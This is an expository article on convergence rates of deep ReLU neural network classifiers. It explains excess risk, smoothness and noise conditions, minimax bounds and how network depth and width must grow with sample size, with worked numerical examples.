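# Convergence rates of deep neural network classifiers: how depth and width must scale with sample size

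## What does a convergence rate say about a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A neural network classifier learns its rule from labelled examples and usually gets better with more of them. Statistical learning theory usually describes this improvement with a convergence rate, a formula such as n^(-1/2) that gives how fast the classifier's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of training examples n grows. For deep networks, the theory must also specify how large the network should be at each n.

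### Inputs, labels and the best possible rule

In binary classification, each input x is paired with a label, +1 or -1. The input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in the unit cube [0,1]^d. Restricting inputs to the cube loses no generality because any bounded set of inputs can be shifted and scaled to fit into it, as Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) point out in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*. The training sample consists of n independent draws from an unknown probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels.

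An input does not always determine its label. For example, two patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses. The theory therefore uses the class probability η(x), the probability that an input x has label +1. The Bayes classifier predicts +1 where η(x) is at least 1/2 and -1 elsewhere, and no classifier has a lower expected error. It still errs at x with probability min(η(x), 1 - η(x)), and more data cannot remove this error. Learning can reduce the excess risk, which is a classifier's expected error rate minus that of the Bayes classifier.

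There is a useful formula for the excess risk. Suppose a classifier f disagrees with the Bayes classifier at x. One of the two errs there with probability η(x) and the other with probability 1 - η(x), so the mistake costs |2η(x) - 1|. Where they agree, the cost is zero. Averaging over the distribution P of the inputs gives

excess risk of f = ∫ |2η(x) - 1| dP(x), taken over the x where f and the Bayes classifier disagree.

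*Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) bases its analysis on this identity. For example, let x be uniformly distributed over [0,1], with η(x) = x. The Bayes classifier switches from -1 to +1 at 0.5 and errs 25% of the time. A classifier that switches at 0.6 disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a tenth of all inputs. Its excess risk is the integral of 2x - 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, which is only 0.01 because disagreements near η = 1/2 add little risk.

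### Networks, and how a sample picks one

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs h_1, …, h_m of the previous layer by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function, as Petersen and Zech (2024) set out in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. Most of the theory uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero:

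output of unit j = max(0, b_j + w_j1·h_1 + … + w_jm·h_m).

The last layer just adds up its weighted inputs and a bias to give one number f(x), and the sign of f(x) is the predicted label. With two units one can already write

f(x) = -1 + 20·max(0, x - 0.45) - 20·max(0, x - 0.55),

which stays at -1 up to x = 0.45, climbs to +1 at 0.55 and remains there.

Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, limit the class of networks from which the classifier is chosen by five numbers: the depth L (the number of layers of ReLU units), the width N (the most units in any layer), the sparsity S (the number of nonzero weights and biases), the largest absolute value B of any weight or bias, and the largest absolute output F. The small network above has L = 1, N = 2, S = 7, B = 20 and F = 1. The limit on weight size matters because large weights let very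 few units approximate a sudden jump. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, sets B = 1, which he considers closer to the weights of trained networks. With that limit, the output of a network with two units in one layer could have a slope of at most 2, instead of the 20 possible above.

Sparsity is separate from the total number of weights. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, was over-parametrised, meaning it had more weights (60 million) than training images (1.2 million). Schmidt-Hieber's class of networks allows this in theory, provided most of the weights are zero.

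The empirical risk minimiser is the network in the class with the lowest average loss on the training sample. In the earlier example with η(x) = x, suppose the sample has inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 with labels -1, +1, +1 and +1. Among rules that switch at some threshold, a switch at 0.3 makes no mistakes on this sample, whereas the Bayes classifier makes one. Counting errors therefore favours the switch at 0.3, even though its excess risk is 0.04. This excess is estimation error, which comes from choosing a rule using a finite sample. If the class contained only thresholds of 0.6 and above, even unlimited data would leave an excess risk of 0.01, called the approximation error.

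Estimation error depends on how rich the class is. A common measure is the covering number, the number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a given distance of one of them. For example, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all constant functions between 0 and 1 to within 0.1. Larger networks have larger covering numbers, which is how network size enters the bounds.

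Minimising the number of errors over a class of networks is computationally infeasible in general, so practitioners minimise a surrogate loss instead. This is usually a function of y·f(x), which is positive when f(x) has the same sign as the label y. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 - y·f(x)). For a label of +1, an output of 0.3 has a hinge loss of 0.7 and an output of -0.3 has a hinge loss of 1.3, although only the second is a mistake. The logistic loss, known in deep learning as cross-entropy, is log(1 + exp(-y·f(x))). With unlimited data and no restriction on f, minimising the hinge loss gives the Bayes classifier itself, while minimising the logistic loss gives the log odds, log(η(x)/(1 - η(x))). At η(x) = 0.9 these targets are 1 and about 2.2, so both have the right sign, which is the minimum requirement for a surrogate loss.

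### Smoothness and noise

A convergence rate holds only for a stated class of distributions, because no rate holds for all distributions. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, recall a classical result of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi that for any learning method and any sequence falling to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the method's error above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. This happens even when the input fully determines the label.

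The most common restriction is Hölder smoothness. For β up to 1, a function g has smoothness β if |g(x) - g(x′)| is at most a constant times |x - x′|^β. For larger β, let k be the largest integer strictly below β. The derivatives of g up to order k must exist and be bounded, and those of order k must satisfy the same inequality with exponent β - k. Near x = 1/2, the function |x - 1/2|^(1/2) has smoothness 1/2, |x - 1/2| has smoothness 1, and |x - 1/2|^(3/2) has smoothness 3/2.

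Readers need to check whether each rate assumes that η is smooth or that the boundary between the classes is smooth. Audibert and Tsybakov stress that neither kind of smoothness implies the other. For example, if η jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 across a straight line, the boundary is perfectly smooth but η is discontinuous.

The noise exponent q describes how rarely η(x) lies near 1/2. It requires, for small t,

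P(|2η(X) - 1| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^q,

where X is a random input and C a constant. With η(x) = x and evenly spread inputs, the probability on the left is exactly t, so q = 1. Flatten the crossing to η(x) = 1/2 + 4(x - 1/2)^3 and far more inputs are ambiguous: the probability becomes t^(1/3), so q = 1/3. In the case of the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 there are no inputs near 1/2 at all and q is infinite. Setting q = 0 imposes nothing. A larger q permits faster learning, for the reason already visible in the integral formula.

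### Upper bounds, lower bounds and exponents

An upper bound concerns one method. It guarantees that the method's expected excess risk is at most, say, C·n^(-a) for every distribution in the class. A lower bound concerns all methods at once: whatever the method, some distribution in the class forces an excess risk of at least c·n^(-a). Between them sits the minimax risk,

minimum over methods of the maximum over distributions of the expected excess risk.

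A method's worst case over a class of distributions is its largest excess risk on any distribution in that class. The minimax rate is the speed at which the smallest worst case among all methods falls as the sample size grows. When the upper and lower bounds have the same exponent, no method can improve on that exponent for the class.

If η has smoothness β and we make no assumption about the noise, the minimax rate is n^(-β/(2β+d)). Kim and colleagues prove that a suitably sized ReLU network with the lowest hinge loss on the sample reaches (log³n / n)^(β/(2β+d)). The two rates differ only by a power of log n, which is what "optimal up to a logarithmic factor" means.

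The exponent translates into a price in data. If the excess risk behaves like n^(-a), halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many examples.

| Rate | Examples needed to halve the excess risk | Starting from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| n^(-1) | 2 times as many | 2,000 |
| n^(-1/2) | 4 times as many | 4,000 |
| n^(-1/10) | 1,024 times as many | 1,024,000 |

All of these occur. Locating a threshold on a line from noise-free labels has rate n^(-1). The exponent β/(2β+d) approaches 1/2 when η is extremely smooth, and it equals 1/10 for β = 1 and d = 8. Only the excess error halves, so if the Bayes classifier errs 10% of the time and the trained one 12%, the trained one's error falls to 11%.

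A minimax rate is also a pessimistic description of any one learning problem. The minimax curve is the upper envelope of all the individual learning curves, and no individual curve has to follow it, because the worst distribution can be different at each n. In practice, the data distribution stays fixed as n grows. Bousquet and colleagues show that the error can fall exponentially fast for every distribution in a class even though the worst-case rate is only n^(-1).

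### Why many input dimensions slow learning

A simple method shows why the dimension d appears in the denominator of the exponent β/(2β+d). The method estimates η at x by averaging the labels of the training inputs in a small cube of side h around x. If the inputs are evenly spread, about n·h^d of them fall inside the cube, so the average has a random error of about (n·h^d)^(-1/2). The average also has an error of order h^β, when β is at most 1, because η varies within the cube. A smaller cube reduces this second error but increases the random error, because it leaves fewer labels to average. The two errors balance at h = n^(-1/(2β+d)), where both are of order n^(-β/(2β+d)). The classifier's excess risk is at most twice the average error in η, so it shrinks at least this fast.

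The term h^d is the problem because small cubes in high dimension contain almost no data. In the standard illustration, given by Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a hundred points cover the unit interval at a spacing of 0.01, but the same spacing in a five-dimensional unit cube takes 10^10 points. Richard Bellman named this the curse of dimensionality.

For β = 1, halving the excess risk takes 8 times the data when d = 1 and 1,024 times when d = 8. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the factor is 2^3074, a number with 926 digits. Schmidt-Hieber, writing about regression (predicting a number instead of a label), calls such rates "extremely slow" and says that even the huge samples in modern applications are far too small to compensate.

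Networks still classify such images well. This is consistent with the lower bound, which means only that some smooth η is this hard to learn, but smoothness alone cannot explain the success. Real data may have simpler structure than the number of inputs suggests, perhaps because many of the inputs are irrelevant or because the data lie near a curve or surface, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) observes. Theorems that use such structure replace d in the rate with a smaller number, the effective dimension d*.

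### Constants, small samples and unverifiable assumptions

The exponent in a convergence rate leaves out the constant in front, which can determine which of two bounds is smaller. A bound of 50·n^(-1/2) has a much better rate than n^(-1/10), but it is the larger bound until n reaches about 17,700. Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, warn that these prefactors can dominate the bound when the dimension d is high. The prefactors in their bounds grow polynomially with d for the hinge and logistic losses and exponentially for the exponential loss, which AdaBoost uses.

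Polynomial growth is an improvement, but the constant can still be large. The approximation bound in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds* (2021) includes the factor 324·B₀²·(⌊β⌋+1)^4·d^(2⌊β⌋+max(β,1)), where B₀ limits the size of the target function and ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. This factor is about 7.5 million when B₀ = 1, β = 1.5 and d = 8.

Logarithmic factors cause a similar problem at realistic sample sizes. With β = 1 and d = 8 again, and every constant optimistically set to 1, the minimax expression n^(-1/10) drops to 1/2 at n = 1,024. The network bound (log³n / n)^(1/10) does not drop to 1/2 until n is about 3.5 million. Below that size, it guarantees nothing better than a coin flip, whose excess risk is never above 1/2. Kim and colleagues state their inequalities for "all sufficiently large n" without giving a threshold. The network may still do well on a small sample,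 but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

The assumptions concern η, which nobody observes. A typical dataset has only one label per input. No finite sample can reveal the smoothness β either, since an infinitely smooth function can pass through any finite set of values at distinct points. Having many people label the same input gives only a rough estimate of η. With 50 votes on an ambiguous input, the standard error is about 0.07 in η, and so about 0.14 in |2η - 1|. The noise exponent depends on how |2η - 1| is distributed even closer to zero than that.

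The votes may not describe the right distribution. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with its categories merged into two classes. The Bayes classifier's error, estimated from about 50 human votes per image, was higher than the 0.05% test error of a Vision Transformer, an image-recognition network. No network can have a lower true error than the Bayes classifier. Ushio and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the labelling, because the voters saw the shrunken images while the original labels in effect date from before the shrinking. They also remark that real datasets often have well-separated classes, which would suit a large q. That makes the noise assumption plausible for many image problems, but it does not measure q.

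## Why must the network grow with the sample, and by how much?

A network of fixed size can represent only so much detail, so for most targets there is a sample size beyond which more data stops helping. A network that grows too quickly has the opposite problem, because a large class contains many functions that fit the sample by accident. For smooth η, Kim and colleagues worked out a growth rate that balances the two. If η has smoothness β and the noise exponent is q, the ReLU network with the lowest hinge loss on the sample has expected excess risk of at most a constant times

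(log³n / n)^(β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d)).

This requires a depth L of order log n, a width N of order n^(d/(d+(q+2)β)) up to powers of log n, and a number of nonzero weights S of order N log n. Setting q = 0 gives the earlier bound without a noise assumption. The proof works by approximating η with a network, turning that network into a classifier, bounding the error from using a finite sample to choose a classifier, and then picking the network size at which this error matches the approximation error.

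### Approximating η with straight pieces

The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, while η may be curved. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that depth makes curvature cheap. His building block is a tooth function g on [0,1] that climbs from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0. Three units compute it:

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) - 4·max(0, x - 1/2) + 2·max(0, x - 1).

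Feeding the output of g back into g doubles the number of teeth, so s repetitions give a sawtooth g_s with 2^(s-1) teeth. Subtracting these sawtooths from a straight line gives a parabola:

x² ≈ x - g_1(x)/4 - g_2(x)/16 - … - g_m(x)/4^m.

After m repetitions, the error is at most 4^-(m+1), and each further repetition divides the largest error by four. With m = 1, the formula gives 1/8 at x = 1/4, where the true square is 1/16, so the error there equals the bound of 1/16. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version with at most five units per layer that needs no more than 11 layers to get within one millionth of x². A network with a single layer of ReLU units needs about 350 units for the same accuracy, because each unit adds only one bend.

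A network that can square can also multiply, because xy = ((x+y)² - x² - y²)/2, and so it can compute polynomials. The rest of the construction is classical. A grid of spacing h covers the unit cube, and near each grid point a Taylor polynomial of η is accurate to order h^β. The network computes all these local polynomials and blends them, using piecewise linear weights that decrease from each grid point toward its neighbors. An error of ξ requires a spacing of order ξ^(1/β), and therefore about ξ^(-d/β) grid points.

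Each grid point needs its own group of units, and these groups sit side by side, which makes the network wide. The multiplications need a depth of order log(1/ξ). Yarotsky's construction uses about ξ^(-d/β)·log(1/ξ) weights. The version used for classification comes from Schmidt-Hieber, who also covers fractional β and keeps every weight between -1 and 1. For β = 2 and ξ = 0.01, the grid spacing is about 0.1, which gives about a hundred grid points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten dimensions.

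Yarotsky also proved that a single architecture whose depth grows only like a power of log(1/ξ) needs about ξ^(-d/β) weights, up to logarithmic factors, to approximate every function of smoothness β, so no other design at this depth could use many fewer. For much deeper networks, his lower bound weakens to ξ^(-d/(2β)).

### From an approximation to a classifier

Let η̃ be a network within ξ of η everywhere. The sign of η̃ - 1/2 is already a reasonable classifier, but the hinge loss penalises timid outputs, and η̃ - 1/2 is never far from zero. Kim and colleagues therefore add two ReLU units that stretch it into a steep ramp:

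f(x) = 2·max(0, (η̃(x) - 1/2)/ξ) - 2·max(0, (η̃(x) - 1/2)/ξ - 1) - 1.

This equals -1 where η̃ is at most 1/2, then rises linearly to +1 at η̃ = 1/2 + ξ and stays there. If |2η(x) - 1| > 4ξ, then η(x) is more than 2ξ away from 1/2, so η̃(x) is more than ξ away on the same side, and f agrees with the Bayes classifier at x. So f can differ from the Bayes classifier only where η is within 2ξ of 1/2.

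Those inputs are both rare and cheap. For outputs between -1 and 1, the excess hinge risk of f (its expected hinge loss minus the lowest possible) is the average of |f(x) - C*(x)|·|2η(x) - 1|, where C* is the Bayes classifier. In the ambiguous region, the first factor is at most 2 and the second at most 4ξ. The noise condition limits the region's probability to C·(4ξ)^q. The excess hinge risk is therefore at most

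8ξ · C·(4ξ)^q, which is of order ξ^(q+1).

The excess misclassification risk is never larger than the excess hinge risk, because |f - C*| is at least 1 wherever f has the wrong sign. With q = 1, halving the error in η cuts the bound on the excess risk to a quarter. Audibert and Tsybakov had found the same power q + 1 for any rule that estimates η and compares the estimate with 1/2. The ramp achieves this power with the hinge loss. It requires a few weights as large as 1/ξ, which turns out to matter very little.

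### The cost of choosing from a finite sample

The class must be large enough to contain f, but the training sample has to pick a network out of that class. The relevant measure of size is the logarithm of the covering number. For networks with depth L, width N, at most S nonzero weights and no weight above B in absolute value, the proof uses the bound

log(covering number at distance δ) ≤ 2L(S+1)·log((L+1)(N+1)·max(B,1)/δ).

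We get the bound by rounding every weight to the nearest point of a fine grid. An error in one weight can pass through up to L layers, and each layer can magnify it by a factor of about (N+1)B. To keep the output error within δ, the grid spacing must be about δ/((N+1)B)^L. The logarithm of the number of grid values per weight is then of order L·log((N+1)B/δ), which we multiply by S to cover all S weights. The large weights in the ramp affect the bound only logarithmically. With L of order log(1/ξ) and S of order ξ^(-d/β)·log(1/ξ), the bound is of order ξ^(-d/β)·log³(1/ξ).

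Let V denote this logarithm, which measures the size of the class. Empirical risk minimisation can select a network with excess hinge risk r only if the network's average loss on the sample differs from its expected loss by about r. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest tool here, bounds the gap between a sample average and its mean using only the range of the quantity averaged. Over the whole class, it allows a gap of order (V/n)^(1/2). Zhang and colleagues point out that this approach can never give a rate better than n^(-1/2), even if the class is tiny, and they attribute the slow rates in an earlier analysis of convolutional networks to it.

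The range is a poor guide for networks that are nearly right. If f agrees with the Bayes classifier on most inputs, the two have the same loss on those inputs, so the difference in loss has a small variance. The noise exponent q determines how small. Suppose f disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a fraction p of the inputs. The excess risk r is smallest when these are the inputs where η is closest to 1/2. Even then, the noise condition forces |2η - 1| to reach order p^(1/q), so r is at least of order p·p^(1/q). Therefore p is at most of order r^(q/(q+1)), and so is the variance.

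An average of n terms with this variance, over a class of size V, strays by about (r^(q/(q+1))·V/n)^(1/2). The excess risk can persist only while it is no larger than this, and setting the two equal gives

r ≈ (V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)).

With V/n = 0.01, the result is 0.1 when q = 0, about 0.046 when q = 1, and 0.01 when q is infinite. The result for q = 0 matches what Hoeffding's inequality gives, and the improvement at larger q comes from the variance.

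Zhang and colleagues turned this style of argument into a general inequality for any Lipschitz loss, meaning one whose slope is bounded. Its distinctive feature is that the comparison need not be with the best possible function, which helps with losses such as the logistic, whose best function can be infinite. For the hinge loss, with outputs clipped to [-1,1] and the one free parameter set to 1, it becomes

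expected excess hinge risk ≤ 2A + 3δ + 32V/n + 8·(4Γ·V/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)).

Here A is the approximation error, the lowest excess hinge risk in the class; V is the logarithm of the covering number at distance δ; and Γ is the constant in the variance bound. Clipping never increases the hinge loss, so the network class needs no limit on its outputs. As the class grows, A falls and V rises, and the formula accounts for this trade-off.

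### Where the two errors meet

The approximation error is of order ξ^(q+1), and the estimation error is of order (ξ^(-d/β)·log³n / n)^((q+1)/(q+2)). Both contain the power q + 1, which cancels when they are set equal:

ξ^(q+2) = ξ^(-d/β)·log³n / n, so ξ = (log³n / n)^(β/(β(q+2)+d)).

Raising ξ to the power q + 1 gives the rate in the theorem. Raising it to the power -d/β gives the width, (n/log³n)^(d/(d+(q+2)β)).

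The 2019 preprint has a slip near the end of the proof, where an exponent in one displayed formula contains d/β but should contain d/((q+1)β). Using the formula as written would give the slower exponent β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d(q+1)). The line before it and the stated theorem are correct, and Zhang and colleagues reach the theorem's rate through their own inequality.

An example with d = 10, β = 2 and q = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, shows what happens away from the balance point.

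| Width | Approximation error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | does not fall | n^(-0.67) |
| n^0.4 | n^(-0.16) | n^(-0.40) |
| n^0.625 | n^(-0.25) | n^(-0.25) |
| n^0.8 | n^(-0.32) | n^(-0.13) |
| n | n^(-0.40) | does not fall |

The total converges at the rate in the slower column. At a width of n^0.4, the network is too coarse to make full use of the data. The estimation column is an upper bound, so the very wide networks in the lower rows may still do well, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

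### Can any method do better?

Not if the only assumptions are smoothness and the noise condition. Audibert and Tsybakov proved a lower bound on the expected excess risk of order

n^(-β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d)).

The exponent is the same, so the network is optimal up to the power of log n.

The lower bound comes from a family of hard problems. The input cube is divided into small cubes of side h, and in each one a coin toss decides whether η rises slightly above 1/2 or dips slightly below it. Smoothness limits the height of each bump to order h^β. The noise condition limits the total probability of these ambiguous inputs to order h^(βq), or about h^(βq+d) per small cube. Each small cube therefore receives about n·h^(βq+d) training examples, but detecting a bias of h^β takes about h^(-2β) noisy labels. When h is of order n^(-1/(β(q+2)+d)), there are just too few examples, so any method must guess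 in a substantial fraction of the cubes. The resulting lower bound on the excess error is of order h^(βq)·h^β = h^(β(q+1)).

The same cubes show that the network must grow with the sample. There are h^(-d) of them, or n^(d/(d+(q+2)β)), which is the width in the theorem without its logarithms. Each cube holds one independent yes-or-no choice, and a ReLU network can label at most on the order of S·L·log S points in every possible way. If that limit is far below the number of cubes, then for some pattern of bumps every network in the class gets the labels wrong on a fixed fraction of the cubes, and more data or better training cannot fix this. The argument concerns only the sign of η - 1/2, so it holds even though a classifier does not need to approximate η itself.

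The lower bound relies on inputs being very sparse where η is ambiguous, which may not be true of real data. Audibert and Tsybakov show that if the input density is bounded away from zero wherever inputs occur, a classifier built on local polynomial estimates of η reaches the faster rate n^(-β(q+1)/(2β+d)), which is optimal when βq ≤ d. For d = 10, β = 2 and q = 1, the exponent improves from 0.25 to about 0.29. The theorem for networks makes no assumption about the input density and does not give this faster rate.

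### What the formulas give for a million examples

With d = 10, β = 2 and q = 1 as before, n = 10^6, and every unknown constant set to one, the results depend heavily on whether the factor log³n is included. Here log³n is about 2,600, so the effective sample size n/log³n is about 380.

| | Without log³n | With log³n |
|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Width N | 5,600 | 41 |
| Nonzero weights S (N log n) | 78,000 | 570 |
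| Accuracy ξ required for η | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The depth is about 14 in both cases. The two widths differ by a factor of about 137, yet both are consistent with "of order n^0.625, up to logarithms". The accuracy of 0.48 in the last row is barely better than the 0.5 guaranteed by the constant function 1/2, which is within 0.5 of every possible η. With the logarithms included, the bound does not fall to 0.03 until n is about 12.6 billion.

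Including the actual constants makes matters worse. Kim and colleagues quote Schmidt-Hieber's approximation theorem with its constants. For d = 10 and β = 2, the narrowest network the theorem covers has 12·10·3^10 units per layer, or about 7.1 million. If η and its derivatives satisfy a Hölder bound of 1, the theorem guarantees that such a network can approximate η to within about 0.44. The theorem also limits the number of nonzero weights, but this limit is above 10^19 and exceeds the total number of weights in the network, so it imposes no sparsity.

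The estimation term is also too large to be informative. The small network in the right-hand column has 41 units per layer, 14 layers, 570 nonzero weights and weights no larger than 1/0.48. For this network, the covering bound at δ = 0.01 gives V of about 190,000, so the term 32V/n in the inequality of Zhang and colleagues is about 6. This is far above 1/2, which a coin flip never exceeds.

The theorem is thus of little use for choosing a width at one particular n, but it does specify the proportion by which the width should grow as n does. With ten times as much data, the network should be about 4.2 times as wide if we ignore the logarithms. If we include them, it should become about 3.2 times as wide as the sample grows from one million to ten million examples. Even these factors are loose, because Zhang and colleagues allow the width to lie anywhere between two fixed multiples of the formula.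 Choosing different multiples changes only the unspecified constant in front of the rate.

The recipe also depends on β and q, which are unknown in practice. Kim and colleagues suggest the usual remedy of splitting the data, training networks of several sizes on one part, and keeping the one that does best on the other. They cite selection methods that add an error of only order 1/n, which is negligible next to n^(-1/4). Practitioners already do something close to this, and it is probably the most usable form of the result. It still requires finding the network with the lowest hinge loss under a limit on nonzero weights, and the authors say that suitable training algorithms for this need more study.

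### Sharper counts of network complexity

The covering bound overcounts in one respect, because different weights can produce the same function. Reordering the units within a layer leaves the function unchanged. So does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z).

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, removed both kinds of double counting. For a fully connected network with S weights and biases in total and H hidden units, they prove

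covering number at distance δ ≤ (C/G)·δ^(-(S-H)),

where G is the number of ways to reorder units within layers and C depends on the architecture and the weight limit. Earlier bounds of this type had the exponent S. The two-unit network that served as the first example, with its ramp from 0.45 to 0.55, has S = 7, H = 2 and G = 2. Its effective number of parameters is 5, namely two bend positions, two changes of slope and one overall height. A matching lower bound shows that S - H cannot be reduced further for any fixed architecture whose hidden layers have at least two units. Deng and colleagues extend the result to convolutional and residual networks as well, with groups of units that share weights taking the place of single units.

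For one layer of 128 units, reordering alone divides the covering number by 128!, a 216-digit number. But risk bounds depend on the logarithm of the covering number, which falls only modestly unless the network is small or shallow. With a single input variable and one hidden layer, the exponent falls by about a third. In a deep network of constant width N, it falls by a fraction of about 1/(N+1), which is 2.4% for a width of 41 and 0.02% for a width of 5,600.

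The new count therefore changes neither the convergence rate nor the recommended growth of the network. It improves the bound at finite n, mostly for networks with few connections per unit. Even if the saving carried over to the sparse networks in the theorem of Kim and colleagues, whose weights and units both number about N log n, it would change only a constant. The more lasting contribution may be conceptual. In regression with Gaussian noise, Deng and colleagues show that for large n no method can guarantee an expected squared error below about (S - H)/n times the noise variance over a fixed class of networks, so S - H is the right measure of how much there is to learn.

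The factor L in front of S in the older bound is harder to dismiss. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved a lower bound for dense networks at least 60 units wide and 60 layers deep. With weights no larger than 1, the logarithm of the covering number is at least a constant times

N²L·log((N+1)^L/δ).

N²L is roughly the number of weights, and the power inside the logarithm contributes another factor of L. A more careful calculation cannot remove this extra factor, because deep dense networks have that much capacity.

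The log³n factor in the rate may still be avoidable. Audibert and Tsybakov match their lower bound with a classifier whose rate has no logarithmic factor, but the classifier searches a finite list of candidate functions η, which is impractical. For regression, Deng and colleagues have log³n in their rate for smooth functions, but they credit Ou and Bölcskei with removing the logarithms when the target is Lipschitz (β = 1). For classifiers trained with the hinge loss, the bounds of Kim and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both keep the factor, and with it the gap between 41 and 5,600 units.

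## How much faster is learning when few inputs are ambiguous?

The noise exponent q measures how rare inputs with η(x) near 1/2 are, and it strongly affects both the convergence rate and the recommended width. To see why these inputs matter, suppose we predict the label of one input by taking the majority of 11 independent labels for it.

| η | Chance of a wrong majority | Cost of a mistake, 2η - 1 | Expected excess error |
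|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 47% | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.2 | 0.049 |
| 0.9 | 0.03% | 0.8 | 0.0002 |

At η = 0.9, 11 labels almost always identify the more likely class. At η = 0.51 they do only slightly better than a coin toss, but choosing the wrong class there adds very little excess error. The inputs that add the most lie in between, where |2η - 1| is of order 1/√m for m labels. As m grows, this range narrows toward η = 1/2, and q describes how much probability remains inside it.

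For smooth η with d = 10 and β = 2, the formulas of Kim and colleagues give the following exponents, ignoring logarithms.

| q | Excess risk falls like | Width grows like | Data needed to halve the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(-0.14) | n^0.71 | 128 times as much |
| 1 | n^(-0.25) | n^0.63 | 16 times as much |
| 10 | n^(-0.65) | n^0.29 | 2.9 times as much |
| ∞ | n^(-1) | fixed | 2 times as much |

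The last two rows require clear labels and also require inputs to become scarce near the boundary, where η crosses 1/2. When β = 2, η has a bounded slope, so it stays close to 1/2 for some distance on either side of the boundary. If inputs are evenly spread there, the share with |2η - 1| ≤ t is at least proportional to t, so q cannot exceed 1.

### A network that does not need to grow

When q is infinite, |2η(x) - 1| exceeds some fixed τ > 0 at every input outside a set of probability zero. This is often called the hard margin condition. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this condition the network with the lowest hinge loss on the sample has expected excess risk of at most a constant times (log n)/n, even if its depth and width stay fixed as n grows.

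The ramp network from the previous section approximates η to within ξ, and it can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where |2η - 1| is at most 4ξ. With ξ = τ/4 there are no such inputs, so one finite network reproduces the Bayes classifier exactly. When q is finite, η may be closer to 1/2 at some inputs than any fixed network can resolve, so ξ has to shrink as n grows.

The rate then follows from the inequality that Zhang and colleagues prove for the hinge loss. The approximation error is zero and the power (q+1)/(q+2) becomes 1, so the bound reduces to a multiple of V/n plus 3δ, where V is the logarithm of the covering number at distance δ. For a network of fixed size, V grows only like log(1/δ), so choosing δ = 1/n gives a rate of (log n)/n.

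The fixed network can still be very large, because its construction needs about ξ^(-d/β) grid points. With d = 10 and β = 2, that is about 3,000 if η always lies below 0.1 or above 0.9, but 3.2 million if η can be as close to 1/2 as 0.4 or 0.6. The dimension therefore still affects the constant in the convergence rate, though no longer its exponent.

The condition is also restrictive when η is smooth. If the slope of η is at most 4, then η can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 only over a distance of at least 0.2. No inputs can occur in between, so an empty strip must separate the two classes.

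### Can the error fall faster than 1/n?

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for infinite q and large enough n, every method has an expected excess risk of at least 1/(32n) on some distribution in the class. Yet Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers under the Hard Margin Condition*, prove rates of n^(-a), where a is above 1 and can be arbitrarily large if η is smooth enough.

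Training minimises the square loss, (f(x) - y)², plus a penalty on the size of the weights. This moves the network's output toward 2η(x) - 1, which is at least τ away from zero, so the predicted label can be wrong only where the output is off by more than τ. For a network of fixed size, the probability that training leaves the output this far from the best available fit falls exponentially with n. The rest of the bound is approximation error, which falls as a high power of the width when η is very smooth. The width can therefore grow slowly enough to preserve the exponential decay and still make the approximation error fall faster than 1/n.

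This requires η to be extremely smooth. For tanh or sigmoid networks with ten inputs, trained with weight decay (a squared penalty on the weights), the exponent a stays below s/(590r²) if η has s continuous derivatives. Here r > 1 describes how flat the expected loss is around its minimisers. Moving the weights a small distance t away from them raises the loss by at least K·t^r, for some constant K. A rate faster than 1/n therefore requires more than 590 derivatives. The function η can be this smooth if it is constant within each class, because the empty strip leaves room for an infinitely smooth transition. For ReLU networks, Tepakbong and colleagues replace ordinary smoothness with a less familiar assumption, that networks of fixed depth approximate η quickly on average over the inputs.

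The two results appear to conflict, perhaps because they make different assumptions about the inputs. Zhang and colleagues' upper bound puts no restriction on the input distribution, and their lower bound holds even if the input density is capped at any fixed number above 1. Tepakbong and colleagues do not require the inputs to have a density, let alone one bounded away from zero.

That last assumption would have removed the conflict, but Tepakbong and colleagues do not make it, so there must be another explanation. If the density is bounded away from zero wherever inputs occur, every region that contains inputs receives its share of the training examples. Audibert and Tsybakov's faster rate under this assumption is already n^(-1.57) for d = 10, β = 2 and q = 10.

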